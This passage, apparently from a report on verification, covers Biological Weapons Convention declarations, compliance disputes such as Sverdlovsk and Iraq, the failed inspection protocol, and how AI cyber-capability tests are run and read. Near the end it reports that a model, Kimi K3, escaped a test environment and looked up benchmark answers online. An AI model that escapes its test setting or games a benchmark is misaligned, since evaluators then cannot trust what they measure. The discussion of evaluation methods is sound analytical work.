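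Most governments rarely or never read other states' returns, though they have access to all of them. In the 2024 survey, 29% of contact points said they never looked at them, 30% said they hardly did, and only 7% read them regularly. Until 2006, the UN printed the returns in one volume, typically over 1,000 pages long, in a mixture of six languages. The returns are now online, but the support unit still has no mandate to analyse their contents and can publish only statistics on who has filed. One of the people Shearer and colleagues interviewed recalled estimates that translating all the returns by hand would cost about $1 million a year, nearly half the Convention's annual budget. The website has offered machine translation since March 2024, but only for public returns, because it relies on outside software.

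### What officials say about them

Shearer's team at Johns Hopkins University interviewed 53 people from 24 countries between May 2023 and January 2024. Of these, 38 worked on or with national delegations and 15 were independent experts. The researchers labelled passages in the transcripts by theme, then examined the most frequent themes and some they had chosen in advance. The sample leans towards enthusiasts, since about half of the invitations to delegations went unanswered and 17 of the 23 delegation interviews were with states that file regularly. The study is therefore better evidence of how people who use the system see it than of why others do not take part.

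Delegations described the domestic benefit most concretely. Filling in the forms made them find out which laboratories their own country had, who ran them and where the law had gaps. Poorer countries also used returns to look for partners and offers of help. Interviewees valued the information on other countries' laws, which gives some idea of how seriously a government takes its obligations. They generally thought CBMs contributed to transparency, but Shearer and colleagues conclude that the measures have not made a meaningful difference to confidence in compliance.

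States have two main reasons for not filing. First, they disagree about whether they have to. The 1986 conference described the measures as "politically binding", and delegations still argue over whether that makes them an obligation or a request. Second, filing seems to bring little benefit for the work involved. The first declaration is by far the hardest because the official has to find out what exists and whom to ask, while later ones are mostly updates. Of the 128 states that had filed for the first time by 2020, 88 went on to file in at least half of the following years. The same few officials often have to write similar reports for other treaties and for the World Health Organization. When fewer states file, the whole collection becomes less useful, which makes the next declaration harder to justify.

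Interviewees complained about the quality of the returns. Some errors are innocent, because states differ on what counts as biodefence or because the official compiling the return never heard about a programme in another ministry. Other gaps are deliberate. Several interviewees said that states share only what they want to and are unlikely to include anything incriminating or anything that others could not already find elsewhere. If that is right, the returns mainly repeat what is available from public sources. No formal procedure exists for asking a state to explain an odd entry, so readers can rarely tell whether an error is deliberate.

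The forms also date from a time when governments worried about large, secret state programmes, for which floor space, staff numbers and vaccine factories were reasonable clues. Work that once needed large-scale production now fits in a much smaller space, and much of the research on dangerous organisms takes place below the highest level of containment, in laboratories that the forms may not cover. The indicators that AI developers report go out of date in the same way, but faster.

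Updating the forms is hard because members distrust one another's proposals. Russia wants a new form on states' military biological work in other countries, and wants form G to cover animal vaccines. Some interviewees saw merit in these proposals, but several considered them politically motivated. One said they would have liked the information in principle, but could not take the proposal seriously because of its apparent motive and the risk that somebody would use the answers for disinformation.

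### Two tests of truthfulness

The Soviet Union filed a return every year from 1987 while running the offensive programme that Yeltsin admitted in 1992. Russia has continued to file, and by 2021 it was one of only nine states that had never missed a year, along with Canada, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States.

A reader in 1990 could not have detected the Soviet programme from the Soviet return, because no form at that time covered offensive work or biodefence. The closest was form A, which covered laboratories that handled dangerous material "for permitted purposes". Soviet officials could omit a weapons institute, on the cynical but literal ground that its purpose was not permitted, or they could list it with a harmless description. The reader had no right to visit and check. A violator could produce a clean return about as easily as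 an honest state, so the return should hardly have persuaded a sceptic.

In 1992, Russia used the newly introduced Form F, which covers past programmes, to acknowledge the Soviet offensive work. A change of leadership and outside pressure led the new government to make the admission, and the form gave it a place to do so. The US government later judged the declaration incomplete and misleading in certain areas.

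The Soviet Union faced no identifiable consequences for submitting false declarations. The declarations were not legally binding, nobody was responsible for checking them, and a state already violating the Convention had little to fear from also breaking a promise to report. Other evidence caused whatever trouble the Soviet Union did face over its weapons programme.

The American case concerns work that the government considered legal. In September 2001, *The New York Times* described three secret projects. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet. The Pentagon had assembled a small germ-production plant in Nevada from commercially available equipment, to see whether terrorists could do the same. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had engineered to overcome a vaccine. The United States had declared none of these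 projects in its returns, although form A had covered biodefence programmes for ten years.

The US government said that all three projects were defensive. Critics replied that the Convention bans devices designed to deliver germs for hostile purposes, with no exception for defence, and that the bomblet, at least, came close to breaking that ban. Although declaring the projects would not have settled that argument, it would have shown that the government was willing to defend the work in front of other members. This is roughly what the system's founders had in mind when they wrote about ambiguities and suspicions. The government had a plausible reason for silence, of the kind that Coe and Vaynman describe, because a full account of what a defence programme is testing also shows an attacker what the programme cannot yet stop.

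This omission had worse consequences than the Soviet one, but they were still modest. The story embarrassed the United States six weeks after it had rejected the draft verification protocol, and supported anyone who suspected that it had done so to hide something. The attacks of 11 September followed a week later, then the anthrax letters, and attention moved elsewhere. No member used the Convention's complaint procedures over the projects, and the United States continued to file declarations every year.

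The Soviet return concealed a huge violation, and the American one left out work that may have been lawful. Until somebody talked, a foreign official who read both could not have told which omission was worse, or even that anything was missing. The system did not check the returns, so the press and other outside sources did. A written return at least lets them compare what they find with what a government declared. When evidence of an undeclared laboratory turns up, the accused government has to explain a specific omission, which is harder to dismiss than a general charge of secrecy.

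### Visits by invitation

Some members have tried to add checks without a new treaty by inviting scrutiny from other states. In 2011, France proposed a peer review system in which a government lets foreign experts examine how it carries out the Convention, including its laws and, if it agrees, its laboratories. France held a pilot in Paris in 2013. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg then reviewed one another, and Germany opened a military microbiology institute in Munich to foreign experts in 2016.

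The hardest case was in Georgia, where Russia had accused the Lugar Center, a public-health laboratory near Tbilisi built with American money, of weapons work. In November 2018 Georgia let experts from 17 countries tour the site and question the staff. The experts reported nothing inconsistent with peaceful purposes. Georgia had also invited Russia, but Russia stayed away and kept making the accusation.

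These visits showed that a military or high-containment laboratory can admit foreign visitors without revealing its secrets, which opponents of inspection had often doubted. They were much weaker evidence of compliance, because the host chooses the site, the date and usually the rooms, so a state with a hidden programme could arrange an equally reassuring tour away from it. Governments with nothing to hide are also the most likely to volunteer. A visit is most useful for answering an accusation about a particular building, but even then it can persuade only people who are willing to come or to trust those who did.

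Members remain divided about whether to hold more voluntary visits. Some regard them as a distraction from negotiating real verification, while others see them as a way to try out methods that verification might later use, as CBW Events explains. Switzerland took the second view in August 2025, saying that voluntary exercises had proven their value. A year later, the working group charged with strengthening the Convention agreed on a text that balances changes to the CBMs against voluntary measures, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The agreement is provisional because the group decides by consensus, and no state is bound by any part of the group's report until they agree on all of it. The group's last session is due on 7–11 December 2026, ahead of a review conference in 2027.

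### The case for the defence

Defenders of the CBMs say critics judge the measures by the wrong standard. Feakes told delegates that CBMs are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification" and were not designed to assess compliance. He presumably used "declarations" to mean the legally required statements that inspectors check under other treaties. Russia and Iran, which agree with the United States on little else in this forum, also told the meeting that CBMs could not replace verification.

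On this view, the returns are supposed to prevent honest misunderstandings. A government that sees a new high-containment laboratory in satellite pictures can look it up, find that its neighbour declared it as a veterinary institute and perhaps phone the named contact. It will still worry about a neighbour it thinks is lying, but it will have fewer false alarms about the others and can focus its intelligence effort on the states it suspects. This aim is reasonable, and the Soviet case does not count against it.

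Returns can't clear up misunderstandings if nobody reads them, and most of the contact points surveyed hardly ever do. The record on contacts is also mixed. Members abolished form D, which covered contacts between scientists, in 2011, and Shearer and colleagues found that only a small number of delegations reported following up on returns with other governments, but 77% of those who answered the survey question saw value in discussing the returns together. The returns also have domestic benefits, since a government needs to know what its own laboratories are doing before it can report on them truthfully.

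Switzerland and Panama also see the CBMs as a possible basis for verification. If members ever agree on it, some of the forms could become compulsory declarations, and inspectors could start with the laboratories listed in them.

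## Disputes over compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention

Members of the Convention can request consultations under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. Governments that stopped believing another member's declarations have seldom done either. Members have held only two formal consultative meetings, in 1997 and 2022, and have taken one complaint to the Council, also in 2022. They dealt with the two best-documented cases of concealment, in the Soviet Union and Iraq, by other means.

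### Two ways to complain

Article V obliges members to consult one another and cooperate in solving problems, but the treaty text sets out no procedure. *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2019), a study from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes how members added one. In 1980 Sweden proposed a committee that would establish the facts before the Security Council considered the political questions. Members accepted part of the proposal, and any member can now request a meeting of experts, open to all members, to examine a problem. The meeting has no inspectors, and because it works by consensus, the accused state can block a finding against itself.

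A complaint under Article VI must include evidence. The UN Security Council can then open an investigation, and parties to the convention must cooperate with it. Britain's original draft of 1969 would have had the UN Secretary-General investigate complaints that a state had used biological weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union removed this provision, so each of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation of itself or an ally. The Secretary-General has since gained a separate power to investigate alleged use, but it does not cover accusations that a state is secretly making weapons.

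These procedures need to clear innocent states as well as expose guilty ones. In their introduction to the essay collection *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, Paxton and Yassif cite a survey of 44 states suspected of pursuing biological weapons since 1915. Of these, 23 had or probably had a programme, three only considered one, and 18 probably never had one.

### Sverdlovsk, 1979

In April and May 1979, people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk died of anthrax. A Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt printed the first rumours that October. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, describe how American analysts then reviewed satellite pictures and intercepted signals from that spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19, and learned that the defence minister had visited the city. They concluded that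 anthrax spores had escaped from a weapons facility.

The Soviet government said that people had eaten infected meat. Anthrax was common among livestock in the region, and vets had reported sick animals before doctors reported sick people. The American evidence was circumstantial, since a government might also set up roadblocks to deal with a natural outbreak. The deaths also continued for nearly two months, which seemed too long for a single cloud of spores. American analysts supposed that the later victims had eaten beef from cattle infected by the cloud.

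The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and long-standing opponent of biological weapons, to review the evidence. He was sceptical, partly because he saw no sign of the intestinal anthrax that infected beef would have caused. An American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. In 1988 Meselson arranged for Soviet doctors to present their account in the United States. They reported 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal, and 64 deaths. Meselson called the meat explanation "completely plausible", and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

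The United States raised the Sverdlovsk outbreak at the 1980 review conference and consulted the Soviet Union privately, without result. It did not go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The city was closed to foreigners, and nobody outside the Soviet Union could examine a patient's records or a body.

Outside investigators gained access only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in the region in 1979, told President George H. W. Bush in February 1992 that the American accusation was right. Meselson's team reached the city that June and returned in August 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team had to reconstruct the outbreak from other sources. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) draws on a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had drawn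 up to compensate their families, interviews with relatives and survivors, gravestones, and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies.

They had home and work addresses for 66 patients and mapped where each had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Fifty-seven had probably been in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city, and three more lived there. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

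The date came from five patients who lived and worked outside the affected area but had attended military reserve classes at a base inside the strip. The classes began on Monday 2 April. According to records from the local airport, the wind blew along the strip for most of that day, but it came from that direction in fewer than 2% of the readings for the rest of April. The first people and animals fell ill two or three days after 2 April.

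An escape of spores from Compound 19 would produce this pattern, but infected meat almost certainly would not, because people would have fallen ill wherever the meat was eaten. Autopsies showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. In experiments on monkeys, inhaled spores had stayed alive in the lungs for weeks, so one release could explain the whole outbreak, including a fatal case that began 43 days later. Meselson had been wrong about the meat, and the American analysts had also been partly wrong.

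The study did not show what Compound 19 was for. Meselson and colleagues estimated that the release weighed between a few milligrams and nearly a gram, which was consistent with the permitted vaccine research that officials there said they had been doing. American weapons specialists thought it must have weighed pounds. Later testimony from inside the programme supported the specialists on the purpose of the site, which had been producing anthrax on an industrial scale. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* attributes the leak to staff who removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and ran the machines for several hours without replacing it.

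Accounts still differed in 1998, when Valentin Yevstigneyev, a general in the Russian defence ministry's biological protection department, said that the laboratory had held only a few ampoules of anthrax for testing vaccines. He claimed that his own computer analysis pointed to sabotage by someone trying to discredit the institute.

### Defectors and visits

People who had worked in the Soviet programme revealed its scale. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. He said that Biopreparat, officially a civilian network that produced medicines, was developing weapons, including strains of plague. Britain and the United States raised his account privately with Mikhail Gorbachev. After months of pressure, the Soviet government let British and American experts visit four Biopreparat sites in January 1991.

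The hosts denied everything and restricted what the visitors could see. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, the visitors noticed dents in the walls of a steel test chamber, which suggested explosions. Their hosts blamed rough workmanship. At Koltsovo in Siberia, a staff member mentioned work on smallpox, but more senior colleagues then denied it. The visitors left convinced that Pasechnik had told the truth, largely because he had told them what to look for; without his information, they would have seen only some oversized laboratories that their hosts explained poorly.

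A Soviet team made a return visit to American sites in December 1991. One member was Kanatjan Alibekov, the deputy head of Biopreparat, who had believed that the United States was hiding a programme like his own. He defected in 1992 and became known as Ken Alibek. He later said that the visit had convinced him that the Americans had given up their programme, but that officials in Moscow still wanted a report that said otherwise.

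In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed on further visits. Experts could go to any non-military biological site at short notice, but visits to military sites had to be reciprocal and follow principles that the three governments had yet to agree. UNIDIR counts three rounds of visits before the process stopped abruptly. The governments never settled the rules for military sites, so the visitors saw the civilian half of the programme but not the military laboratories, such as Compound 19. Russia wanted equal scrutiny of its partners, and its experts were suspicious of an American drug company's plant because the US Army had built it for biological weapons in the Second World War.

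The visits failed to establish whether Russia had fully ended its biological weapons programme. They helped bring about the admissions of 1992, when Russia also gave up the right it had reserved to retaliate with such weapons. But Russia kept its military laboratories closed, and Western governments continued to doubt its assurances. If Russia had ended the programme, opening those laboratories would have been its best chance to show it.

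### Iraq

Iraq is the clearest case of a state that first lied about having a capability and then failed to prove that it no longer had one. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire and of lifting economic sanctions, and set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to verify it. The Convention's own procedures played no part. UNSCOM's inspectors could go anywhere, interview staff, take samples and destroy equipment, and no inspectorate under an ordinary treaty has had comparable powers.

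Iraq declared in April 1991 that it had no biological weapons programme. That August it admitted to some military research, which it called defensive, and it kept to roughly this account for four years. It told inspectors who visited Al Hakam, a remote desert plant, that the plant made animal feed.

They broke the story by doing accounts. Bacteria grow in a nutrient mixture called growth medium, which hospitals use in small amounts to diagnose infections. UNSCOM asked foreign suppliers for their sales records and learned that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of it in 1988. Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the purchase would have lasted them almost two centuries, although the medium keeps for only a few years. It had also come in large drums, while hospitals buy small packs. The inspectors subtracted what they could trace from what Iraq had imported:

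39 tonnes imported − about 22 tonnes traced = about 17 tonnes missing

Iraq said that an official had ordered too much growth medium by mistake, and that rioters had destroyed the missing part at provincial hospitals after the war. UNSCOM told the Security Council in April 1995 that it did not believe this. On 1 July Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin in bulk, but denied putting them into weapons. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Within days Iraq acknowledged that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents, and handed over a large collection of documents.

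UNSCOM could expose the lie because Iraq's claim of innocence implied that 39 tonnes of growth medium had gone to peaceful uses, which inspectors could check. After 1995 Iraq claimed that its staff had secretly destroyed all the weapons and agents in the summer of 1991 and kept no proper records, which was much harder to check. Kamel, whose defection had prompted the admissions, told the inspectors the same thing. They could confirm much of what he revealed about the programme, but they had no comparable way to confirm that nothing was left.

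Iraq offered evidence by letting inspectors dig up bomb fragments and sample the soil where it said its staff had dumped anthrax. The fragments showed that Iraq had destroyed some bombs, and the soil could show that anthrax had been there, but neither could show how much anthrax there had been, which the inspectors needed to know. Iraq's accounts did not establish the amount either. In January 2003 Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors by then, reported that about 650 kilograms of imported growth medium were missing from Iraq's latest declaration. That was less than 2% of the 1988 purchase, but he said it was enough to make about 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax. To prove its "cannot" claim by accounting, Iraq would have needed near-perfect records of a programme it had spent years hiding.

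Iraq's earlier lies made the task harder. It had issued several declarations that it called full and complete, and inspectors had found each of them false, so another one had almost no credibility. Western intelligence agencies also had reports of mobile weapons laboratories, which inspectors could not refute by searching buildings. The reports came mainly from an Iraqi informant who turned out to have made them up. American infiltration of UNSCOM, which Coe and Vaynman blame in part for Iraq's failure, gave Iraq a reason to restrict access, and each restriction looked like concealment. Saddam later told an FBI interrogator that he had also worried about looking weak to Iran.

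The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. Their own investigators, the Iraq Survey Group, had more than a thousand staff and worked in a country the allies controlled, with many of the Iraqi scientists in custody. They found no stocks of biological weapons and judged that Iraq had probably destroyed them in 1991 and 1992. They also learned that one part of Iraq's account had never made sense because Iraqi scientists had poured out anthrax near one of Saddam's palaces and had been too frightened to tell anyone. Innocent people may therefore leave gaps in the evidence for reasons unrelated to the accusation.

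Some "cannot" claims are easier to prove than Iraq's. A state that has never had a large weapons programme has no remains of one to account for. South Africa did have nuclear weapons, but it gave them up and convinced inspectors in the early 1990s with production records and nuclear material that they could measure precisely. Biological weapons are harder to account for because bacteria multiply, so a state that truthfully accounts for every litre it ever made may still have kept a vial from which to start again.

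### Cuba and Ukraine

Cuba made the first formal use of Article V. In December 1996 an insect pest, *Thrips palmi*, attacked potato crops in the province of Matanzas. Cuba accused the United States of releasing the insects from a State Department crop-duster that had flown over the island that October. A Cuban airline pilot had seen the aircraft emit a mist. The United States said the crop-duster's pilot had released smoke to make his position visible.

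Members met in Geneva in August 1997 under a British chairman and heard both sides. They could compare flight times with the insect's life cycle and its spread elsewhere in the Caribbean, but nobody could test what had come out of the aircraft ten months earlier. Several governments later wrote that they saw no link between the flight and the pest. The chairman reported in December that members could not reach a definite conclusion because the subject was technically complex and time had passed. UNIDIR still regards the consultation as a success of sorts, because Cuba, the United States and many other members were satisfied with how it went. It gave Cuba a hearing and kept the dispute from escalating, although it did not clear the United States.

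After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia alleged that the United States was running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. It presented documents about American funding, collections of dangerous organisms and shipments of samples, as well as an American patent for a drone that could release infected insects. The United States and Ukraine acknowledged the funding but said that it paid for detecting disease and storing organisms safely, as part of a programme that had begun by securing what the Soviet weapons effort had left behind.

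Much of the Russian evidence therefore fitted both accounts. Public-health laboratories keep dangerous organisms and send samples abroad, and a patent for a device does not show that anyone in Ukraine built it. A formal consultative meeting in September 2022 ended without consensus. Most governments that spoke rejected the charge, while a few supported Russia or said questions remained.

In October Russia made the first complaint under Article VI of the Convention and asked the Security Council to set up a commission of its 15 members to investigate. On 2 November Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal needed nine votes, and even with nine it would have failed because the three states opposing it had vetoes.

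The vote ended the complaint without an inspection of the laboratories. Ukraine could not offer a convincing visit while Russian troops were on its territory, and Russia had stayed away when Georgia opened the Lugar Center to foreign experts in 2018. Any visit seems unlikely to have changed Russia's position, but it might have mattered more to the ten governments that abstained.

### The attempt to add inspections

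Member states had tried to set up inspections under the Convention long before the Ukrainian dispute. In 1991, with the Soviet and Iraqi programmes in mind, they created VEREX, a group of government experts, to study the scientific and technical side of verification. Its mandate was to look for measures for determining whether a state was developing, producing or keeping biological agents without a peaceful justification.

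The experts examined 21 measures, some used on site and others from a distance. They agreed that no single measure could verify compliance, but that some could in combination. For example, a satellite picture can show an undeclared building but not what happens inside. An inspector who knows where to look can then sample a fermenter there. Overall, the group cautiously concluded that the measures could be useful "to varying degrees" in increasing confidence.

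In 1994 the convention's members created the Ad Hoc Group to draft a legally binding protocol. The protocol's supporters modelled their proposals on the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors began work in 1997. States would have to declare biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories and other relevant sites. Inspectors would routinely visit declared sites to encourage accurate declarations. They could also investigate suspected attacks, and could inspect any site at short notice if another member suspected a violation.

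Negotiators put disputed wording in square brackets. In a draft attached to a report by the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997), even the word "verification" was bracketed. Several states ran practice inspections at vaccine plants and biodefence laboratories to show that visits could work, but according to UNIDIR, these did not appear to win over any opponents. By the end of 1999, the draft was part of a 310-page report full of rival versions. In March 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, replaced the bracketed wording with his own guesses at a compromise.

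On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the text. Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002), in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*, write that governments knew the United States was critical of the text, but few expected it to reject the whole negotiating format as well. The negotiations collapsed, and that December the United States tried to end the group's mandate.

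Mahley, presenting the American case, said that the protocol would not help anyone verify compliance, because a cheat could work at an undeclared site or disguise a weapons plant as a vaccine factory. He also said that inspections would put biodefence and company secrets at risk. The United States also feared that the protocol would weaken its controls on the export of dangerous technology.

European governments and other supporters replied that the protocol would make cheating riskier and more expensive even if it did not catch every cheat, since a state would have to hide a programme from routine visits and short-notice investigations and keep its own employees from talking. Suppose that inspections had a 20% chance of exposing a secret programme each year, and that each year were independent of the others. The chance of exposure over five years would then be 67%. The United States would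 reply that the years are not independent. If inspectors miss an undeclared site in the first year because they don't know it exists, they will probably miss it in the fifth.

Critics of the protocol also warned that inspections could create false confidence. If a government thinks there is a 50% chance that another state is cheating, a clean result from an inspection that catches only 20% of cheats should lower that estimate to about 44%. If the government wrongly believed that the inspection catches 80%, it would lower the estimate to 17%. This risk is a reason to report an inspection's limits honestly, and it counts against inspecting only if governments cannot be trusted to take those limits into account.

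Supporters answered the concern about secrets by pointing to the chemical weapons inspectors, whose rules let a host cover equipment, restrict sampling and negotiate which rooms to open. The draft protocol had similar safeguards. These eased the American objection that inspections would expose secrets, but strengthened the objection that they would miss violations, because a host allowed to hide a trade secret can also hide a violation. This is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe, and Tóth's compromise left many negotiators worried about both problems.

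Iraq's case offers evidence for both supporters and opponents of the protocol. Inspectors uncovered a programme by checking invoices, which suggests that inspections can work even in biology. But they needed four years, extraordinary powers and the pressure of sanctions, none of which the protocol would have provided. The protocol would probably have been more useful for exposing careless or half-hearted violators than for catching a state as determined as the Soviet Union. It would also have created a permanent staff of skilled investigators, which did not exist when Cuba made its complaint and could have helped those defending Ukraine against accusations.

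### The working group in late 2026

Members did not take up verification again as a group until 2022. The United States had softened its position in 2021 by proposing a working group to consider measures, including ways to better assure compliance (CBW Events, 2022). The 2022 review conference set up a working group with a mandate covering seven topics, including verification, scientific developments, and help for poorer members with peaceful uses of biology.

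The group will not agree on inspections. At most, it will recommend that the 2027 review conference create another group, open to all members, to discuss compliance and verification. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) reported a clear consensus for that step in February 2026, but disagreement over what the new group may discuss. The chairman's draft used the phrase "possible legally-binding measures". Some delegations object that verification cannot work unless it is legally binding, while others want to allow voluntary measures alongside a binding core.

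Members also disagree about what to verify. The United States proposed limiting the discussion to Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require their destruction. Other members want to verify "all provisions", which would include the promise in Article X to share biological technology for peaceful purposes. An exporting country that refused to sell a fermenter might then have to defend its own compliance. In August the Dutch diplomat coordinating the talks proposed wording based on Article I that covers prohibited activities, quantities of agents, and equipment. According to a United Nations transcript, he wanted to avoid prescribing too closely what the experts should discuss. By the end of the August session, members had agreed to almost all of this part of the text.

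The secretariat calculated that delegations had accepted 93.5% of the report, formally or in informal talks. That figure overstates the progress, because the remaining passages include the hardest questions, such as whether the new bodies must take every decision by consensus. CBW Events reports that Russia and Iran have raised most of the objections in recent sessions, although the United States has also reopened several points. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), published by NTI, a Washington non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, lists controls on technology transfers among the most contested issues.

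The group has only its five-day December session left to finish its work. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding". If the group succeeds, members will still have to negotiate what to verify, who will verify it and what happens when a state refuses. The chairman has suggested putting some decisions into effect at the 2027 conference itself, because the one after that is not due until 2032.

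## What a capability test can and cannot establish

A tester with access to an AI model can give it a task and watch, which is the most direct evidence anyone can get for a capability claim. UN inspectors in Iraq, by contrast, had to work out from invoices and soil samples what a hidden programme had produced. But the result of a capability test also depends on choices the tester makes before the model starts work. For example, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, in April 2026 and got a different result when it repeated the test a month later.

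### From tasks to a score

The tester first chooses tasks to stand in for the ability being tested. AISI used two kinds of task to test how well the model could attack computer networks. In a capture-the-flag challenge, which tests a narrow skill in isolation, the model has to exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". In a cyber range, it has to chain many steps together to attack a simulated network. One of AISI's two ranges, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The other, Cooling Tower, requires a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

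Next, the tester fixes the tools and the computing budget. AISI directed the model to attack and gave it access to the network, so the test did not cover how an attacker first gets in. AISI set the budget in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. It allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on the harder challenges and up to 100 million per attempt on The Last Ones.

The tester then runs the model several times, because its output is partly random and it may fail at a task it completed earlier. AISI averaged five runs on the harder challenges and ran ten attempts at The Last Ones.

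A computer can check whether a model captured the flag, but the tester still has to decide what counts as a success. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives results for ExploitGym, a set of 898 known software flaws. For each flaw, the model has to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to take control of the program. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, but used the intended flaw for only 157 of them and found another way in for the rest. The older Claude Opus 4.6 captured 36 flags, 15 of them through the intended flaw. Mythos Preview's score is therefore about six times as high if every captured flag counts, and about ten times as high if the model must use the intended flaw. Requiring the intended flaw is better for measuring a particular skill, but a defender should probably care about every captured flag.

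The tester also has to check that the model solved the task itself. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, escaped a test environment in August and looked up a benchmark's answers online. ExploitBench, another set of exploit tasks, guards against some shortcuts by replaying each attack with the program's memory arranged differently, so that a memorised address won't work. Its designers also scan the records of each run for cheating.

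AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It finished The Last Ones, a simulated attack with 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, completed 16. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access. The test ranges had no defenders or defensive software, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI would not say whether the model could beat a well-defended network.

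The model failed to complete the Cooling Tower range, but AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. It got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections, so the run gave little information about the industrial part. The model's performance on the ranges was also still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to do better with more.

### The retest in May

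In May AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before.

A claim that a model cannot do something has to name the exact version of the weights (proving that customers are using that version is a separate problem), and it lapses when the developer trains the model further. Claude Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower in AISI's April runs, but in May a model with the same name could. Epoch AI, a research group, attributes some of the public argument about the model to confusion between versions. Some testers had used the early version, which was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, while others had used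 the stronger one that Anthropic gave to its partners.

Ten attempts are too few to show clearly how much of the improvement came from the new checkpoint. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate from about 26% to 88%. If the two versions had been equally good at The Last Ones, luck alone would have put the newer one at least three successes ahead nearly one time in five. The newer version did better on both The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but the April version may also have been able to complete Cooling Tower occasionally.

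### How little a run of failures proves

Testers who work at 95% confidence rule out any success rate *p* that would have made the observed failures less than 5% likely. After ten failures in a row, which have a probability of (1 − *p*)^10, the highest rate they can't rule out is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

Ten failures thus leave open the possibility that the model succeeds about one time in four. Further failures bring the limit down slowly, to roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts:

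| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

If each attempt cost $168, the cost of a break-in to AISI's Zero Energy network with GPT-6.2 Astra, 300 attempts would cost about $50,000. A bigger problem than cost is that the figures in the table apply only to the set-up the tester used, and a fault in that set-up can make every attempt fail for the same reason. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every attempt at 10 million could have seen Mythos Preview fail a thousand times and concluded that its success rate was below 0.3%, although it succeeded in around 30% of attempts with 100 million tokens.

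The choice of tasks can mislead in the same way. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, whose 41 tasks use flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 never reached arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached it on 20 tasks on average. No successes in 41 tasks would put the upper limit on K3's success rate at 7%, but only for similar tasks, and it is hard to know which tasks are similar. K3 solved 33.3% of Moonshot's in-house test, which also requires arbitrary code execution but uses a different set of flaws. It also completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. Someone who read only the ExploitBench result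 could easily have concluded that K3 was not yet a capable attacker.

### How much elicitation changes the score

A failed test shows only that the model did not do the task in one particular set-up, so a tester who wants to support a claim that it "cannot" do the task has to try hard to make it succeed. Several recent measurements show how much this effort, called elicitation, can change the result.

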